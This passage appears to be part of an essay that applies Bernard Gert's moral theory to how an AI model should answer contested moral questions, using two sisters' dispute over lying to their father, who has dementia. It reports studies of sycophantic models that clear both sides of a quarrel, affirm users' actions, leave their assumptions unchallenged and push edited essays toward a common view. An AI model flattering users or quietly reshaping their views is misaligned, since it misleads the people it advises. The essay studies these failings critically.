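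4. **Exchange reasons and vote again.** Each participant reads the best arguments for the other side. After the final vote, those who still disagree say which of Gert's four sources explains it.

The following invented results, from 100 people, show how one might read such a study.

| Violation | Would allow it at first | Would allow it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a minor promise to help an injured stranger | 93 | 100 |
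| Writing a false thank-you note for an ugly present | 60 | 45 |
| Treating a patient who has refused life-saving treatment | 35 | 30 |
| Paying a friend to write one's coursework | 20 | 1 |

The note and the treatment would both look weakly justified, even though most people reject them at the end. In the coursework case, a sizeable minority is in favour at first but nearly all of them change their minds, which suggests that most had not thought about everyone doing the same. The one remaining supporter's reasons need a closer look, because she may have a defence that the others missed, or she may be in favour only because she plans to buy an essay herself.

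The researchers would have to decide in advance what disqualifies a vote. Otherwise they could remove any dissent they disliked and report that everyone agreed. A false belief about the case would disqualify a vote, and so would making an exception for oneself. An unusual ranking of harms should not, unless the ranking is plainly irrational.

Researchers could give models the same test but, instead of making them choose an action, ask whether all, some or none of the people would still allow the violation at the end, and ask for the best case on each side. *MoReBench* (2025) shows that marking such answers is feasible. It scores a model's moral reasoning rather than its final choice, using more than 23,000 criteria that people wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Repeating the questions after a story about a foul smell would show whether the model's answers were stable.

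A model could err by telling the author of the thank-you note that only one answer is acceptable, or by telling the student that buying coursework is a matter of personal values. A benchmark that rewards a model for being unsure in every hard case would miss the second mistake, and one that rewards it for matching the majority would miss the first.

The test would still fall short of Gert's ideal. People may give in to the majority because they are tired of arguing, and a panel drawn from one profession in 1963 might have approved of Chester Southam's cancer cell injections even after careful discussion. Holding the test in several countries would guard against some of this. If panels in Nigeria, South Korea and Canada all rejected a violation, local prejudice would be a less likely explanation. If one country's panel unanimously accepted a violation and another's unanimously rejected it,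 a researcher who looked at only one of the countries would think the question settled. But on Gert's definition the violation would be weakly justified in both, provided that neither panel had its facts wrong or was making exceptions for its own side.

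## Should an AI change its moral advice to suit the person asking?

Maya and Ruth's father has dementia. Several times a week he asks where his wife is, although she died two years ago. Maya tells him she is at the shops, because the truth makes him grieve as if he were hearing it for the first time. Ruth thinks he deserves the truth, however often he asks. One evening each sister, without telling the other, asks the same AI assistant whether the lies are wrong.

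Maya is breaking Gert's rule against deception, which still protects their father because he is conscious and used to be a moral agent. Informed, impartial, rational people could disagree about whether to publicly allow what she does. Some would be glad that their children might one day spare them the same grief, while others would hate to know that nobody would have to tell them the truth once they became confused. Her lies are therefore probably weakly justified.

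Both sisters want only the assistant's opinion. An opinion on a contested question seldom harms anyone directly, so a company has more freedom over the moral advice its assistant gives than over the acts it helps with. But advice can mislead. If the assistant tells Ruth that no decent person would lie to her father, it gives her a false belief about everyone who disagrees with her, including her sister.

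### Four ways to answer

Gert never wrote about moral advice from machines, but his premises bear on four policies that a company could choose for contested questions.

The assistant could **lay out the range** of reasonable views, telling both sisters that thoughtful people disagree about such lies and explaining what each side fears. If Gert is right, thoughtful people do disagree. This also gives each sister a fair account of the other's reasons, which she may well lack. Maya, for example, may not have asked herself whether she would want her own children to lie to her. But someone who has agonised for months may already know both sides and want help deciding. This policy also requires the assistant to tell contested questions from clear ones. If it laid out two sides on tricking an aunt out of her savings, it would be treating an unjustified violation as a matter of opinion.

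**An assistant could answer from the values the user has stated.** Suppose Maya says she cares above all about sparing people pain. The assistant could reply that, in that case, she has good reason to carry on lying. Rational people can rank harms differently, and showing Maya what her own ranking implies leaves the decision to her. Gârbacea makes a related point, that nobody can average people's moral frameworks into one answer without imposing a particular set of values. The assistant has to keep the condition in its reply. "If sparing him pain matters most to you, the lies make sense" is true whoever reads it, but "the lies are right" leaves out the other acceptable answer.

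The assistant could **give everyone the same answer**, telling both sisters that it would keep telling the lies. An answer that ignores who is asking cannot flatter anybody, and outsiders can check it. The sisters could compare answers without either feeling betrayed. The policy need not be arrogant, since people ask friends about such questions, as Gert noted, and friends usually give an opinion. But a friend advises only a handful of people, while a company that chose one answer would take the same side in millions of families.

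**The assistant could decline to judge.** The company behind it has never met the sisters' father and will not have to live with the result. Declining openly breaks no moral rule, and it may lead the sisters to talk to each other or to a nurse who knows him. But it also withholds the most useful thing an adviser could offer, an option neither sister has considered. For example, asking their father to talk about his wife might comfort him without a lie, and would then be morally better than lying. Declining is even worse in clear cases, such as when a man asks whether he may take his aunt's savings and needs to hear that he may not.

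Gert wrote that showing a question to be unresolvable "should promote moral humility or tolerance in people on both sides". This tolerance is an attitude towards opponents, so people with firm opinions can have it too. An assistant expresses it most directly by laying out the range of acceptable answers. One that gives a single answer, or answers from the user's values, can express it by adding that other answers are acceptable. One that stays silent does not express it, because Ruth may go on thinking that her sister is simply dishonest.

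The policies also work well in sequence. The assistant can begin with the range, help Maya apply her own values if she asks, and give an opinion if she still wants one, as long as it would give Ruth the same opinion.

### One quarrel, two verdicts

An assistant that tells Maya the lies are fine and tells Ruth they are wrong is being partial, even though an impartial person could give either answer. None of Gert's ten questions about an act is about who wants to know, so the same judge must give the same act the same verdict whichever party is asking. Similarly, a football referee may reasonably call a borderline tackle a foul or let it go, but he is biased if he calls it a foul only when the home side suffers it.

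Basing advice on a user's stated values may look like the same fault, since Maya and Ruth would again get different answers. A company can tell the two apart by swapping the sisters' positions while keeping their values fixed.

| What the user cares about most | If she is the one lying | If her sister is the one lying |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing people pain | The lies make sense | The lies make sense |
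| Honesty | The lies are hard to defend | The lies are hard to defend |

An assistant that follows the user's values gives the answers in the table, which differ between rows but not between columns. A flattering assistant defends the lies whenever the user is telling them and condemns them whenever she objects to them. A useful test is the woman who values honesty but is lying to her father. If the assistant never tells such a person that her conduct conflicts with her values, it isn't basing its answers on those values.

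In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for a model protecting a user's self-image too much, by showing language models both sides of the same quarrel. They took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used, choosing cases where readers had decided that the writer was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions, answering only "at fault" or "not at fault".

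On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 percent of the pairs. In one pair, a parent told a daughter "You know nothing, you are young and stupid" in an argument about birth control, and the daughter later refused to help. GPT-4o found neither at fault, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only the daughter. The share of pairs in which a model cleared both parties ranged from 15 percent for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 68 percent for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22 percent.

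A high rate of clearing both parties can come from leniency as well as flattery. A model that tossed a coin would clear both 25 percent of the time, and one that cleared 70 percent of people at random would clear both in 49 percent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) without favouring anybody. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer seemed to be involved in the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and that of a large Llama model rose from 67 to 68. The slant of the story may therefore matter more than who is asking. This would not help the sisters much, since each tells the story her own way.

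*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful versions lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. On Gert's account, losing a detail can change the kind of act a story describes. If Ruth mentions that their father always said he wanted the truth, and Maya leaves this out, the assistant has a different answer for each sister to Gert's question about the desires of the person harmed, and can give them different verdicts without being partial.

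A good adviser would ask about what a person takes for granted before judging, but models seldom do. Cheng and colleagues gave models 3,777 statements that each rested on an assumption, such as a user's belief that a partner doesn't care about them, and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86 percent of the time.

Clearing both parties can also be innocent, since sometimes nobody is at fault. The forum's readers could choose that verdict, but the models could not. The readers had not chosen it in these quarrels, so a model that cleared both sides was usually departing from their judgment. For Maya and Ruth, though, it could be the right answer, because a model can consistently tell both sisters "Neither of you is doing wrong" but cannot consistently tell each of them "you are right and your sister is wrong".

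Newer models still clear both parties to a quarrel, and how often they do so depends on whether people use the consumer app or the programming interface for developers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the paired quarrels to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both ways. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in its app. DeepSeek did so much less often in its app, at 43 percent against 82.3 percent through the programming interface. Random variation between answers does not explain the difference, since the apps gave the same result all three times in 91 percent of cases.

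Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps were responsible. They cite a review in which 96 percent of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on programming interfaces, so most published figures may poorly reflect what the public hears. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is impartial has to test the product that Maya and Ruth use.

People's preferences help explain the flattery, since companies train models on the answers that people prefer. In the advice questions that Cheng and colleagues examined, 38 percent of the preferred answers offered emotional validation, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones, and 58 percent were indirect, compared with 54 percent. These gaps are small, but training can amplify them. Cheng (2025) found that models affirmed what users had done 50 percent more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation. According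 to Cheng and colleagues, people become less likely to take responsibility and apologise after a model validates their actions, so if the assistant sides with both sisters, each may wait for the other to apologise.

An assistant can adjust its warmth to the user without changing its moral verdict. Three of the four measures in *ELEPHANT* score each reply on its own, and one of these counts emotional validation as a mark of sycophancy. According to *FIGS* (2026), this measure penalises appropriate warmth along with flattery and can pass replies written to be cold. Comparing the answers to both parties avoids much of this problem. The assistant may console Maya and be brisk with Ruth, if each prefers that, as long as it reaches the same conclusion about the lies.

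Among several remedies, Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating "when it is appropriate". This mostly failed, because the models then validated either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Asking for two opposite perspectives worked better in one respect. In ordinary requests for advice, GPT-4o had accepted the user's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did, and with this instruction it did so 9 points less often. This is some evidence for laying out the range of views, although the researchers warn that people may not want two opposing opinions on a painful subject.

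### Answering from a measured value profile

People rarely state their values at the start of a conversation, so researchers have tried measuring them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents read 57 descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Their answers give a score for each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A positive score means that the respondent cares about that value more than about her values on average.

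A language model then rates how relevant each value is to the user's question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers and picks the two values with the highest products. Here is how it might work for Maya, with invented scores.

| Value | Maya's score | Relevance to her question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Being dependable | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
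| Achievement | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The system would pick caring and dependability. It would ignore achievement, the value Maya cares about most, because it has nothing to do with her father's question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using the chosen values. The simplest was to name them in the model's instructions. They also tried adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, and training a small add-on for each value. They tested these methods on invented dilemmas between two conflicting values, using 152 real profiles chosen from a survey of 959 Americans. They scored how closely the order of values in an answer matched the order in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and had a separate model, GPT-4o, rate from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its advice.

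| What the model used | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The two chosen values, in the instructions | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The two chosen values, in the instructions and through add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts barely helped. A company that guessed Maya's moral outlook from her age and politics would have profiled her for almost no gain. Naming the two relevant values did better on both measures than supplying the whole profile.

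The strongest method lowered the score for reasoning quality by more than half a point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the automatic judge marked answers down partly for the values themselves, since it gave lower scores to answers that favoured ambition or status. Human raters' average scores fell less, from 4.10 with no tailoring to 4.04 when the instructions merely named the values and 3.88 with the strongest method. But the raters agreed with one another very little, so their averages don't establish how much the reasoning suffered.

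Some of the loss could be real and caused by the tailoring. The judge was instructed to check whether an answer dealt with the main trade-offs. The system names the values a user cares about, and can also tell the model to play down relevant values that she cares little about. An answer that follows these instructions well may leave out what the other side would say, which Maya most needs to hear to understand Ruth.

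Readers may not have noticed much tailoring. When the instructions named two values, 51 participants rated those values' presence in the answers at 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 without tailoring.

Tailoring an answer to someone's values can also distort its facts. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite answers to express chosen values, then scored how much of the original meaning survived. When Gemini 3 Pro had detailed instructions about values, its score fell to 0.49 out of 1. They also trained a small separate model to do the rewriting, rewarding it for both preserving the meaning and expressing the values. It scored 0.87, but matched the target values slightly less closely than Gemini did. An AI should give both sisters the same medical facts about grief in dementia.

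A value profile differs from a ranking of harms. Schwartz includes power over other people and control of resources in his list of values, without judging which values are good. Gert allows people to disagree about whether grief is worse than being deceived, but he does not count wanting money as an impartial reason to deceive someone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote their dilemmas so that both sides were defensible, which roughly limited their method to contested questions. If a company used the method on every question, a user who put wealth first might get sympathetic advice about deceiving his aunt for her savings. The company would therefore have to decide whether a question was contested before looking at the user's profile.

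### Echo chambers and a single voice

If an assistant always bases its answers on Maya's values, she will keep hearing good reasons for what she already thinks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list respect for people's values among the benefits of personalised models, but warn that such models may reinforce users' biases and divide society into groups that seldom meet an opposing view. They base this warning mainly on experience with social media and recommendation systems, and did not run their own experiment.

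Gert would object to an echo chamber because it might make Maya and Ruth morally arrogant, with each coming to think that anyone who disagrees with her must be ignorant or callous. He would not object to the sisters' disagreement itself.

Tailored advice may also lock people into their present views. After another year of looking after her father, Maya may feel differently about lying to him, but an assistant that relies on last year's questionnaire will keep giving her advice based on her old views. Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, accepts that this "value lock-in" is a risk, along with filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, but thinks companies can manage it by limiting how far models adapt.

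The risk of manipulation is harder to remove, because the feature that makes tailored advice helpful also makes it persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh admit that no change to their method can solve this. A care home that knew Maya's profile could present sedation to her as the kindest way to spare her father pain, and to Ruth as the honest alternative to lying. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when an answer has been fitted to their values. They also say that a profile should be used only with consent that the user can withdraw. Disclosure would work better if users could also see the answer that someone with other values would have received.

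Giving everyone the same answer avoids these dangers but creates others, because somebody has to choose that answer. Kirk and colleagues complain that models have typically learned from the feedback of fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers. Their example is a model that described mainly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A model's default moral views can be just as culturally narrow, and this is much harder to notice.

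An assistant's default answer can also spread through the population. Suppose 60 percent of people would allow lies like Maya's and 40 percent would not, and that a popular assistant always defends the lies. If one in ten of the remaining opponents changed their minds each year, only about 14 percent of the population would still object after ten years (0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.14), though nobody would have discovered anything new about dementia or deception. This change would not be a disaster in itself, since the majority's answer is acceptable. But if the default turned out to be a mistake, as the medical profession's tolerance of Chester Southam's experiments was, few people would be left to object.

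Experiments on writing show that models can shift opinions without being asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they wished. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those written without AI. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than in the group without AI. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the others were.

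The experiment does not prove that the model changed the participants' opinions, because they chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids this problem by comparing revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared the results with the students' revisions.

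The students made small changes that went in many directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, to a worrying extent even when the researchers asked only for corrections to grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After a Claude model corrected the grammar, the essay argued that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which turned the student's doubt about the cars into a plan for adopting them.

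Similar changes may affect how people judge one another's work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared one human review and one model review for each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models scored papers a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar narrowing in application essays and suggests that AI-generated text can affect even people who only read it.

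The evidence for a single voice is therefore more direct than the evidence for echo chambers. Models from rival companies already tend to take the same side in hard cases, while the studies of quarrels show them agreeing with whoever tells the story. Both could happen at once, with Ruth and Maya each being told in the same words that she was right.

Both dangers are smaller if the assistant also mentions the other acceptable answer, which can take just one sentence. When Maya asks what follows from her values, the assistant can add that someone who put honesty first could reasonably disagree. It can add the same sentence if it instead gives both sisters its own opinion.

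The essays on money and happiness also show where balance is inappropriate. Suppose Maya writes to Ruth to explain why she lies to their father, and asks the assistant to tidy up the letter. She is no longer asking for moral advice, so the assistant should correct the spelling and leave her argument as strong as she made it.
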